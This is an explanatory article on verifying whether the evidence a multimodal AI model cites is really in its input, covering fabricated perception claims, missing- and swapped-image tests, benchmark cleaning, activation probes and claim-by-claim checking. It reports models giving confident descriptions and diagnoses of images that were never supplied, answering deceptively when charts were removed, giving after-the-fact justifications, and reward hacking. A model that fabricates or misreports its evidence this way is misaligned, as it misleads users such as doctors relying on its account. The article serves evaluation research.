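# Checking whether the evidence a multimodal model cites is really in its input

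## What it means for cited evidence to be in the image

Multimodal AI models take images, documents or video together with text and reply in text. People use them to read charts, go through scanned forms and answer questions about photographs. The models often justify an answer by listing what the input shows, but the list can include things that aren't there. Checking cited evidence means comparing the list with the input, which is separate from checking whether the answer is right.

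A photograph of a shop, 1000 pixels wide and 800 high, shows the lights on, one customer, and a poster in the window. Someone asks a model whether the shop is open. The model answers yes, "because the lights are on, two customers are at the counter and a neon OPEN sign hangs in the window", and gives a box to mark the sign. The shop is open, but the photo contains no second customer and no neon sign, and the box is on the poster.

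The model's *justification* is everything it writes in support of its "yes", from a single clause to several pages of reasoning. A *perception claim* is a statement in the justification about what the input shows ("the lights are on"), as opposed to an inference from it ("so somebody is serving"). A perception claim that the input doesn't support is *fabricated evidence*. The term applies regardless of intent, so it covers a model that misread the poster as well as one that wrote "neon OPEN sign" because the phrase so often goes with open shops. It applies even if the model's answer is correct.

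### Why accuracy is not enough

An answer can be right or wrong, and the evidence for it real or fabricated. For the shop, the combinations look like this:

| | Real evidence | Fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "Open: the lights are on." | "Open: a neon OPEN sign hangs in the window." |
| **Wrong answer** | "Closed: there is no OPEN sign in the window." | "Closed: the lights are off." |

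A wrong answer based on real evidence is easy to overlook. The window really has no OPEN sign, but that doesn't show the shop is closed, since many open shops don't have one. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both mismatches from one model, which reached correct answers after misdescribing images and a wrong answer after an accurate description.

Accuracy doesn't measure whether the evidence a model cites is in the image. If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, its score is 80% whether all 80 answers rest on real evidence or all 80 rest on invented evidence. The score also wouldn't change if a new version of the model switched from one to the other. *VISTAQA* (2026), a benchmark that scores answers together with the image regions offered for them, reports a substantial gap between correct answers and correct evidence, even for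 the strongest systems.

Pointing to the wrong part of an image hardly matters when a model gives the right answer about a shop window. It would matter in a case that Chen, Li and Peng (2026) describe in *VIGOR*, where a model correctly reports pneumonia from a chest X-ray but points to the wrong part of the lung. A doctor who follows the pointer would examine healthy tissue. Chen and colleagues ask for "double correctness", meaning a right output on the right visual basis.

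### From picture to words

In most multimodal models, a vision encoder (a neural network for images) first turns the photograph into a list of vectors, each summarising roughly one small patch. A language model then receives those vectors with the question and samples its reply piece by piece from a probability distribution over possible continuations. That distribution depends on the image vectors, but also on the question, the words already written and what the language model learned from text in training. After writing "the shop is open because", the model is therefore fairly likely to mention an OPEN sign whatever the photo shows, or even without a photo.

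Training doesn't necessarily fix this. *Look on Demand* (2026) sets out the standard objective, which is to choose the parameters Θ of encoder and language model that maximise

p_Θ(a | I, q),

the probability of the reference answer a given the image I and the question q. No term in it concerns evidence. If the language model can guess the answer from the question, training counts that as success, and in the paper's own experiment a model kept surprisingly high accuracy with no image at all.

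Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, a series of intermediate steps before the final answer. Uppaal and colleagues sort these steps into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which work on facts already stated. Only the perception steps can be true or false descriptions of the image. Some traces also contain images. The model calls a zoom tool, which returns a crop of the original image, and the model continues writing with the crop added to its input.

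A trace that comes before the answer may not record how the model reached it. Uppaal and colleagues point out that the encoder's features can lead straight to an answer through a language habit or a spurious correlation, in which case the trace is a justification after the fact, even though it appears first.

The box in the shop example is a *region citation*, a pointer to the place in the input where the model locates its evidence. Other region citations are points, crops and page elements. The usual way to compare two boxes is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

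IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose the model's box for the "sign" runs from pixel 650 to 850 across and from 200 to 400 down, and a person's box around the poster runs from 600 to 800 across and from 200 to 400 down. Each box covers 40,000 pixels. They share 150 × 200 = 30,000 pixels and together cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 50,000, so the IoU is 30,000 / 50,000 = 0.6. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0, so 0.6 is a respectable score. But it only measures overlap with the poster, because IoU compares the boxes' positions and ignores their labels. No IoU can be computed for the sign itself, because the image contains no sign to draw a reference box around. *VISTAQA* deliberately includes questions of this kind.

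### Presence, support and use

Whether the sign is in the photo is only part of what someone might want to know about it. Cited evidence has three properties worth keeping apart:

- *Presence*: the cited thing is in the input as described.
- *Support*: the cited thing, if present, is a reason for the answer.
- *Use*: the cited thing affected the answer the model gave.

*EVA* (2026), which describes a system that gathers visual evidence with tools, requires both presence (E ⊆ I) and support (E ⇒ a), where E is the evidence, I is the image and a is the answer. The arrow is stricter than support needs to be, because evidence can make an answer more likely without proving it. For example, lights that are on make it more likely that a shop is open. The formula doesn't cover whether the model uses the evidence, although *EVA* lists a model that ignores its own evidence among the problems to solve.

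A fuller set of conditions comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers from documents that a search has fetched, and cites them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document is among those fetched, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Presence is easy to look up for documents but is the hard part for images, because a person, or another model that can also be wrong, has to look at the image to decide whether the window holds a neon sign.

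Cited evidence can be in the image and affect the model's answer without supporting it. Suppose a model says a shop is "open, because there is a poster in the window", and painting over the poster changes the answer to "closed". The answer depended on the poster, but a poster is no reason to think a shop is open. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which models were asked whether an image would persuade people of a message. For "Make coffee at home", a model judged a kitchen scene persuasive and cited the coffee machine, which is in the picture. The people who rated the image found it unpersuasive, and the presence of a coffee machine doesn't show that they were wrong.

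A cited detail can be in the image and support the answer without the model having used it. In "Open, because the lights are on", the lights may be on and may be good evidence, but the model didn't use them if it would have given the same answer to the same photo with the lights off. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that learned the capital of Germany in training, answers "Berlin", and then attaches a retrieved document that happens to agree. A reader can't distinguish this citation from one to a document the model actually used. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the share of such unfaithful citations at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions.

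*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a related failure with a picture. A model answers correctly although its written reasoning miscounts the objects. When the researchers edit the image so that the correct answer changes, the model repeats its old answer, a failure that reading its reasoning more carefully wouldn't have revealed.

Evidence that isn't in the image can't have affected the model's answer, even if it would support that answer. For example, a neon OPEN sign would be an excellent reason to say a shop is open if the sign existed. But a sign that isn't in the photo has no pixels, so it can't have changed the encoder's output or anything computed from it.

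A justification can misname something else that influenced the answer. Perhaps the vectors for the poster resembled those for a sign and made the model more likely to answer "open". Or perhaps the words "neon OPEN sign" appeared in a reasoning trace and influenced the answer that came after them. The "two customers" are a borderline case because the image shows only one customer, but that customer may well have affected the answer. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) found cases of this sort in *SPD-Faith Bench* by comparing images in pairs. The model's attention, a measure of how heavily it weights each part of the image, was on the right region, but the text gave that region the wrong attribute.

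If someone covers the cited box and the answer changes, something in the box affected the answer, but the change doesn't show that it was the neon sign the model cited.

### Two senses of "faithful"

Researchers tend to use the word "faithful" in two senses. A justification can be faithful to the image, meaning that its claims about what the image shows are true, or faithful to the model's reasoning, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer.

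Work on explaining AI systems is usually about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process behind a prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They think confusing the two is dangerous, and give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. They also conclude that people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. In the shop example, a person can check whether the window has a neon sign, but the check doesn't show what led the model to its answer.

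*Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the two senses *perceptual* faithfulness (to the input) and *behavioral* faithfulness (to the model's decision process). One of its examples asks for the colour of a bicycle and the number of cars in a photo. The model writes that the bicycle is yellow, probably because of a yellow bus nearby, and answers "yellow and no cars". The paper classes this as behaviorally faithful but perceptually unfaithful. However, the example doesn't establish behavioral faithfulness, because an answer can match the model's written reasoning without having come from it.

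They concentrate on perceptual faithfulness, partly because they hypothesize that behavioral consistency tends to follow once the reasoning is grounded in the image. That looks doubtful, since "the lights are on" is true of the shop whether or not the lights affected the answer. Lee and colleagues separately measured whether the justification's claims are true of the image, whether the decision agrees with the justification, and whether the decision shifts when the cited evidence changes. Training on more varied justifications improved grounding and agreement, but there was a trade-off in sensitivity to the evidence. This result is consistent with the hypothesis that better grounding brings agreement between justification and decision, but not with the hypothesis that it makes the decision depend more on the cited evidence.

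Terms differ so much between papers that it pays to look at what each one measured:

- The "visual faithfulness" of Uppaal and colleagues is presence.
- Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, define faithfulness as a match with the model's actual reasoning. They test use by corrupting parts of the trace, but they also score faithfulness by asking a second model whether the cropped regions are relevant to the answer and sufficient for it, which is support.
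- Rahman et al. (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, put grounding in the image and answers that change with the evidence under the single heading "behavioral faithfulness".
- Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, have a table of right and wrong answers, grounded and not, much like the one for the shop. In theirs, "grounded" means that the answer stays the same when the model receives only the relevant objects and changes when it receives only irrelevant ones. That is mostly use.
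- Chen and colleagues use "rationale", elsewhere a word for the written justification, to mean the part of the image the model relied on.

Even a direct test of whether a model uses an input doesn't show how the model computes its answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) has a model commit to the answer it would give with a different set of inputs, then supplies those inputs and compares the two answers. The comparison shows whether the model's account predicts its behaviour, and the paper expressly makes no claim about internal computation.

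### Birds, rewards and a second model

Fabricated evidence predates today's multimodal models. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species to build a system that named the species of a bird in a photo and gave a reason. They argued that a good explanation has to describe the bird in the photo and mention what sets its species apart. A western grebe and a Laysan albatross both have a white neck and a black back, but the grebe's red eye distinguishes it from the albatross.

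These demands can conflict. A comparison model that received only the species name wrote that a downy woodpecker had "a red spot on its head". Many downy woodpeckers have one, but the bird in one of the photos didn't. The full system, which also received the photo, left the spot out for that bird. A wrong label could still mislead it, though. When the researchers gave it a photo of a cliff swallow labelled as a painted bunting, it described colours that weren't in the picture.

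To get distinctive sentences the researchers used reinforcement learning. In this kind of training the model produces an output, a scoring rule gives the output a number called the *reward*, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a sampled sentence w with reward R(w), the update follows

∇E[R(w)] = E[R(w) ∇log p(w)],

where p(w) is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, E is the average over sampled sentences, and ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the parameters. Put plainly, each sampled sentence becomes more probable in proportion to its reward. The update contains no information about *why* a sentence scored well.

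In the bird system, the reward was the probability that a separate text classifier gave to the correct species, based on the sentence alone and not the photo. "A red spot on its head" therefore got the same reward whether or not the woodpecker in the photo had one. The model was encouraged to describe the actual photo only by another part of the training, in which it learned to reproduce human descriptions of that photo.

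Some rewards still have no term for evidence. In *Seeing with You* (2026), the reward for the component that answers questions is 0.9 times a correctness score plus 0.1 times a format score. If both scores are 1, "open, because the lights are on" and "open, because of the neon sign" both receive 1.0. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its reward without doing better at what the designers wanted to measure.

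In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers compare phrases from the first bird paper's 2016 model with 2,000 test photos. About 77% of the phrases matched, but only 52% of the sentences had every phrase right. This drop is roughly what we would expect if errors were independent, in which case 59% of two-phrase sentences and 45% of three-phrase sentences would be fully correct.

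To address this, they added a second model, the phrase-critic. For each photo, the explanation model sampled 100 candidate sentences. A simple program cut them into phrases such as "red beak", an off-the-shelf localiser drew a box for each phrase and scored the match, and the critic combined the phrases, boxes and scores into one number per sentence. The system then dropped the clumsy sentences and kept the highest-scoring one left. Training the critic required sentences that were slightly wrong. Sentences from other photos tended to be either absurd or accidentally true, so the researchers swapped details instead, changing "yellow belly" to "yellow beak", for example.

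The critic raised the share of fully correct sentences from 52% to 62% (51% to 60% in the paper's running text), which still left errors in well over a third of the sentences it picked. The share of correct phrases rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%. Either the errors were concentrated in fewer sentences or the critic favoured sentences with fewer phrases.

The critic's mistakes show that either the claim or its box can be wrong while the other is right. The critic accepted "red beak" for a bird that had a black beak and was holding a red fruit, and the box was in the right place. For another bird, "red feet" was correct, but the box missed the feet.

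*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that answers a question about an image, then writes a reason and marks the evidence with a heat map. When asked "Is this a healthy meal?", it answers no, mentions the hot dog and highlights it. To score the heat maps, the researchers showed people the image, the question and the answer and had them outline whatever most clearly justified that answer. These outlines record where people see support for the answer, so they don't show what the model used.

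*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes *introspective* explanations, which report how the network decided, from *justification* explanations, which offer evidence for the answer that the network may not have relied on. Their model produced one attention map while answering and another while justifying. It answered correctly about two photos of skiers. In both, the answering map centred on the skis and legs, while the justifying map pointed to different evidence, which the written reason then mentioned.

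## Removing the image to see whether the model still describes it

The easiest way to test whether a model could have described the neon OPEN sign without the photo of the shop is to remove the photo and ask again. This requires no labelled data, bounding boxes or access to the model's internals.

1. Ask the question with the real photo and keep the whole reply, justification included.
2. Ask again in the same words with no photo, and don't mention that the photo is missing.
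3. Ask with a blank image, then with a photo of another shop, then with something unrelated, such as an X-ray.
4. Repeat each condition a few times. Models sample their replies, so two replies to the same photo also differ.
5. Compare the perception claims as well as the answers. A shop is either open or closed, so the answers will often agree by luck.

| What happens | What it shows | What it leaves open |
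|---|---|---|
| With no photo, the model says that it can't see one | It can flag a missing photo | Whether it describes real photos correctly |
| With no photo, it gives the same details as before | The question alone is enough to produce them | Whether the photo also contributed when it was there |
| With no photo, it gives different details | It invents details when it has nothing to go on | Whether the details it gave with the photo are true |
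| With another shop's photo, it describes the new shop | Its description depends on the image | Whether each detail is right |
| With another shop's photo, it repeats the old details | They didn't come from the new photo, unless the two shops share them | Where they came from |

### Descriptions of pictures that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran the missing-image test on leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote a set of 200 questions about pictures, called Phantom-0, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, and sent them without any pictures. They call a reply a *mirage* if it describes the nonexistent picture with no sign of doubt. They used GPT-5 as a *judge model* (a model that checks replies) to decide whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted every reply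 that did neither as a mirage.

Without the images, the models still gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number as "BYR 3342" and reported ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the textbook details of that tissue.

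Mirage rates depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so a rate means little without the prompt that produced it. Adding an ordinary instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. Chat interfaces flagged missing images more often than APIs did, but telling the model that the message had one attachment largely removed that difference. The judge checked for doubt, not visual detail, so the one-word answer "Mars" would count the same as a paragraph about the planet's polar ice cap.

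Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" was among the common answers, but diseases combined were more common, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload fails silently, a user could get an alarming diagnosis based on no image.

### Right answers without pictures

Models also get many benchmark questions right without the images. To express this as one number, Asadi and colleagues define a *mirage score*:

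mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

MMMU-Pro is a benchmark of 1,730 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of them (829) correctly without the images and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them, is 47.9 / 76.0 = 63%. The researchers report an average mirage score of 70–80% across four models and six benchmarks.

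Lucky guesses inflate these scores. The paper describes MMMU-Pro's questions as having four options, so random guessing would get 25% right and earn a mirage score of 25 / 76 = 33%. Counting only accuracy above chance, GPT-5.1 kept (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 45% of its accuracy without the images. Guessing inflates scores more on the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, where the questions were yes-or-no and random guessing would get half of them right.

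The paper also states that accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them in every pairing of model and benchmark, but its own counts include an exception. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro got 335 of 1,042 questions right without images (32.1%) and 68.8% right with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of the X-rays, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

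The comparison was uneven because the small model had trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's own questions. Its win shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be guessed from the questions, but we can't learn much from it about how well the other models read X-rays. The small model's explanations are harder to dismiss. They were convincing even though it had no X-rays, so a convincing account of an X-ray is no evidence that the model had access to one.

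People who build benchmarks often search for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is gone and asking it to guess. This method seems to miss many of them. When Asadi and colleagues added that instruction, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. They suspect that the model works in a different mode when it "believes" it has an image, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence about the mechanism. The instruction also asked for a written reason, which may have affected accuracy.

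Their remedy, B-Clean, cleans an existing benchmark for a particular group of models:

1. Run every model on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Discard each question that any of them got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the discarded questions and any public training set, and discard whatever it gets right too.
4. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

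Applying this with three models and without the optional step left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. The models' ranking changed on two of the benchmarks. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%.

B-Clean also discards some questions because a model guessed correctly. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of questions, and B-Clean would discard all of those even if every question required its image. The 15.4% score is below the 20% expected from random guessing among MicroVQA's five options, so the remaining questions probably include many whose wording points to a wrong answer. The researchers advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't part of the cleaning.

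### Blank and swapped images

A missing image is the easiest version of the test, and developers can train models to pass it. OpenAI removed images from requests during GPT-5's training and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task, according to the model's system card (2025). When charts were removed from chart questions, GPT-5's reasoning version answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the older model o3. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar test with absent attachments.

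Yet GPT-5 is among the models with high mirage rates on Phantom-0. The two tests used different questions, settings and grading, so the results don't contradict each other, but a good score on one missing-image test doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show how narrow the effect of such training can be. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different mixtures of examples. With a correct image, the target was the right answer. With a blank or wrong image, it was a refusal. The first three columns of figures give the share of replies that the judge counted as mirages:

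| Fine-tuning examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, unrelated | Refusals on correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Correct and blank | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Correct, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

The model trained on correct and blank images would pass a blank-image test perfectly, but it answers nearly every question about a wrong image as if it were the correct one. Adding wrong images to the training mostly fixed this, but the model then refused more than a fifth of the questions it should have answered. Swapping in an image of the same kind is the most demanding version of the test and the best choice if there is time for only one.

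Swapping the image also makes replies harder to grade. Suppose we replace the photo of the shop with one of another shop with its lights off, and the model replies "closed, because the lights are off". The reply accurately describes the new photo, but a judge given only the reply can't verify that. Ahmed and colleagues therefore gave their main judge a caption of the image actually shown. They counted a reply as a mirage if it neither flagged the problem nor described what was there. Before the extra training, the ten models they tested had mirage rates of 45% to 88% with this judge, and 70% to 98% with one given only the replies. Even the main judge's rates are probably too high, because on 420 replies labelled by people, only about 60% of those it flagged were mirages, though it flagged 96% of all the mirages.

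*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including newer ones, on correct, blank and swapped images. Its mirage rate is the share of all inputs where the image was blank or swapped and the model answered with no sign of uncertainty. A quarter of the inputs are correct images, so the rate can't exceed 75%. Multiplying it by 4/3 gives the share among blank and swapped images alone, which is 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi-K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4. The judge read only the replies, so some of the replies counted may accurately describe the swapped image.

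A second prompt asked the models to answer and also to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank. On the same scale, the rates fell to 15% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16% for Kimi-K3 and 24% for GPT-5.4. So these models can usually identify an image that doesn't fit the question, but often don't mention it unless the prompt asks. When Ahmed and colleagues had a weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, classify the image first, mirages nearly vanished, but the model failed to answer 71% of the questions that did have the right image.

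Miah and colleagues also built a filter that runs before the model answers. It uses a separate image-and-text network to measure how well the question matches each patch of the image. The filter works well when the image is unrelated to the question, but when the question was about one chest X-ray and the image was a different one, its underlying score did no better than chance. Because a filter of this kind only estimates whether the image suits the question, it also can't confirm that a specific detail, such as a neon sign in a shop window, is present.

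### Why training leaves room for mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to the standard training objective, which rewards a model for making the reference answer probable. They prove that the best possible model that ignores images falls short of the best possible model overall by only

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer that remains. The difference is the information that the image adds for someone who already knows the question.

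Suppose that 90% of the shops in a training set are open and that the photo always shows whether a shop is open. Without the photo, the uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, and with it, zero. Ignoring the photos therefore adds 0.47 bits per question to the model's average loss. If 99% of the shops are open, it adds only 0.08 bits, so training does little to make the model use the photos.

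The usual training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't penalise anything a model writes about them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. People tend to photograph and ask about noteworthy things, which could explain why invented scans so often show disease. However, their derivation assumes that the model averages over likely images, and they didn't observe this inside a model.

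### From an absent image to a present one

If a model writes "the lights are on" without a photo, the question alone was enough to produce the sentence, but the model may still have used the photo when it had one. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images, and in their data the images raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 28 points. To find out whether the lights in a particular photo affected what the model wrote, we would have to change only the lights.

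Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for an answer inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a reply. They wanted probes that could tell, with the image present, whether a reply really relied on it. Nobody can observe that directly, so they trained the probes on a stand-in label:

- A reply is mirage-like if the model gives the same answer without the image, in similar words.
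- A reply is not mirage-like if, without the image, the model expresses uncertainty or says that it can't answer.
- They left out the cases in between.

To stop the probes from just recognising topics, the researchers reworded each question several times and paired versions of the same question that had received different labels.

On radiology questions, a linear probe on the activations passed between layers was right 75% of the time for a small model, Ovis2.5-2B, and 72% for a larger Qwen3 model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a classifier using only the text of the replies was right about 60% of the time. On the other two benchmarks, the same kind of probe was right only 57–58% of the time for the Qwen3 model. The activations contain some signal, but not enough to judge individual replies.

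Another type of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 96–97% accuracy on the radiology questions. That accuracy adds little in practice, because anyone who has run the model both ways can work out the label by comparing the two replies.

The label is the least reliable part of the method. If the lights in the photo are on and the model would have guessed so anyway, its replies with and without the photo will match, and the label will be "mirage-like" even if the model took the detail from the photo. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the label a heuristic and their results correlational. They also suggest that mirages come in two forms, one in which the model builds something like a false image internally and one in which it answers only from patterns learned from text. Their evidence is that the probes work better on some benchmarks than on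 others. But when they separated the questions that seem to need an image from those that don't, the probes didn't improve, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

### Questions about things that aren't there

A question can also presuppose something that the image doesn't contain. Someone might ask, "Is the neon OPEN sign to the left or right of the door?" when the photo of the shop shows no such sign. The model has the photo, but both "left" and "right" would be wrong.

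Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, built a test of this kind from 258 photographs. For each one, they chose an object that is in the picture, such as a newspaper, and a similar-looking object that isn't, such as a magazine. They then asked four questions per photo and ran ten models, five of them in a reasoning mode as well. Average accuracy over all the runs was:

| Question | Example | Accuracy |
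|---|---|---|
| Is the real object there? | "Is the newspaper in the image?" | 97% |
| Is the lookalike there? | "Is the magazine in the image?" | 78% |
| Where is some other absent object? | A question about a random object's position | 73% |
| Where is the lookalike? | A question about the magazine's position | 44% |

The gap between 78% and 44% means that in at least a third of cases, a model correctly denied that the magazine was there when asked directly, but answered as if it were there when the question assumed it was. Some of these replies may just be accommodating the question's wording, as a person asked where "the magazine" is might point to the newspaper without correcting the word. Anyone relying on the reply would still be left with a false statement about the image.

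For the five models tested with and without reasoning, accuracy on the hardest question fell from 61% to 40% when reasoning was on. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best model without reasoning, fell from 75% to 37%. Wang and colleagues think that models keep the false premise as they reason and treat weak visual cues as support for it. A long reasoning trace full of visual detail therefore doesn't show that the model checked whether the object exists.

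Text that accompanies the image can have a similar effect. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) paired pictures of odd scenes with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 26% with the image alone to 8% when the false sentence was added. The result depends heavily on how the sentence is written. When another model wrote the false sentences for a subset of 100 pictures, GPT-5.1 got 68% right.

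## Checking a justification claim by claim

To find out which details in a justification are right, we have to leave the photo in place and check the claims against it one at a time:

1. Split the justification into steps, usually sentences.
2. Separate the steps that describe the image from those that draw inferences.
3. Break each perception claim into single facts about an object, an attribute, a count, a relation or a piece of text. Replace each pronoun with the thing it refers to.
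4. Check each fact against the image.
5. Add up the results.

In the shop example, the model wrote that the shop is open "because the lights are on, two customers are at the counter and a neon OPEN sign hangs in the window". "The shop is open" is an inference. The rest describes what the model reports seeing, and it can be split into eight claims. Suppose the only customer in the photo is standing at the counter.

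| Fact | Kind | In the photo? |
|---|---|---|
| The lights are on | Attribute | Yes |
| There is at least one customer | Object | Yes |
| There are two customers | Count | No, one |
| The customers are at the counter | Relation | Yes, for the one who is there |
| There is a sign | Object | No, a poster |
| The sign is neon | Attribute | No sign to check |
| The sign reads OPEN | Text | No sign to check |
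| The sign hangs in the window | Relation | No sign to check |

The error rate depends on the unit. The justification is one sentence and contains a false claim, so 100% of its sentences are wrong. Two of its three clauses (67%) are wrong. Five of its eight facts (63%) are wrong if the last three count as false, or two of five (40%) if those three are left out. All four figures are defensible, but rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers counted the same way.

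Replacing pronouns matters because nobody can check "it is lit" without knowing what "it" is. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fact lists from Gemini 3 Pro with lists that people had written for the same sentences. The model scored 81.8 out of 100 on word overlap when it replaced pronouns before splitting each sentence, 78.8 when it did both in one pass, and 79.8 when it left the pronouns in.

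### What gets lost in the splitting

Splitting a false claim too finely can make it pass. Suppose the shop photo also shows a neon lamp behind the counter and a cardboard box printed with "OPEN THIS END". If we split the claim about the sign into "something is neon", "the word OPEN appears" and "something hangs in the window", the lamp, the box and the poster each make one part true, even though there is no neon OPEN sign. Similarly, if "two customers" becomes "there is a customer" and "there is another person at the counter", a careless checker can match both to the same man.

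Checkers make this mistake even when nobody has split the claim. In *Seeing is Believing*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an earlier model a photo of a person in black near a white wall and asked it to find a person in white. The photo contained a person and something white, and the model marked a match. It's therefore safer to keep the identifying description in every fact, for example by checking "the sign in the window is neon" instead of "something is neon".

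A splitter can also miss a sentence's presuppositions. "The neon OPEN sign is lit" asserts that the sign is lit and presupposes that it exists. If the fact list contains only "the sign is lit", a checker may see a brightly lit poster and mark the claim as supported. The list needs a separate entry for the sign's existence, which the checker should verify first.

If an image has no sign, a judge model asked to verify "the sign is lit" may still assume there is one, as many models did when asked where an absent lookalike object was. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *ReactBench* when they edited objects, such as a skateboard's wheels, out of photos. Nine Qwen and InternVL models correctly answered between 39% and 65% of the questions about the missing objects.

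Inferences can also contain perception claims. "Since the sign says OPEN, somebody must be serving" looks like a reasoning step, so a checker that skips reasoning steps will not check whether the sign says OPEN. The evaluation method of Uppaal and colleagues has this gap because it labels each sentence as either perception or reasoning and judges only the perception sentences. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows a step to have several labels. Recognising the Eiffel Tower in a photo, for example, takes both perception and knowledge. In its data, 50% of the steps involved perception and 60% involved reasoning, so at least 10% involved both.

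Claims about absence are also easy to overlook. "There is no CLOSED sign on the door" describes the image, just as "there is an OPEN sign" does, but it's harder to check because the checker has to search the whole door rather than confirm one spot.

### Checkers for a single fact

The simplest check is to compare the claims with a list of what the image contains, which somebody has to make first. CHAIR, an early measure for image captions, is the proportion of objects mentioned in a caption that aren't in the image. Given a list of the objects in the shop photo, it would catch the neon sign. It would miss the second customer, because "customer" is on the list, and it ignores colours, positions and text.

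**Object detectors and text readers** can replace the handmade list. *ZINA*, by Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, describes an earlier system, UniHD, that extracts claims from a model's reply and checks them with such tools. A text reader can check the claim that a sign reads OPEN, and a detector can count customers by counting the boxes it draws around them. Neither helps much with a claim like "the shop looks busy". Errors can also come from the detector or from the step that decides what to look for. Uppaal and colleagues found both kinds when they gave a judge model boxes from the detector Grounding DINO, and the boxes rarely helped.

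**Yes/no questions to a judge model** can check any claim that fits in a sentence. FaithScore, from 2023, uses a language model to break a reply into single facts, then asks a multimodal model about each one. However, many judge models strongly favour one answer. Guo and colleagues tested several on 3,000 descriptions of objects written by 18 models, which people had labelled as accurate or not. LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, rejected 99% of both the false and the true descriptions. GPT-4o had the opposite bias, accepting 94% of the true descriptions but catching only 31% of the false ones. When asked to explain its verdict, it caught 54% of the false descriptions but also rejected more of the true ones.

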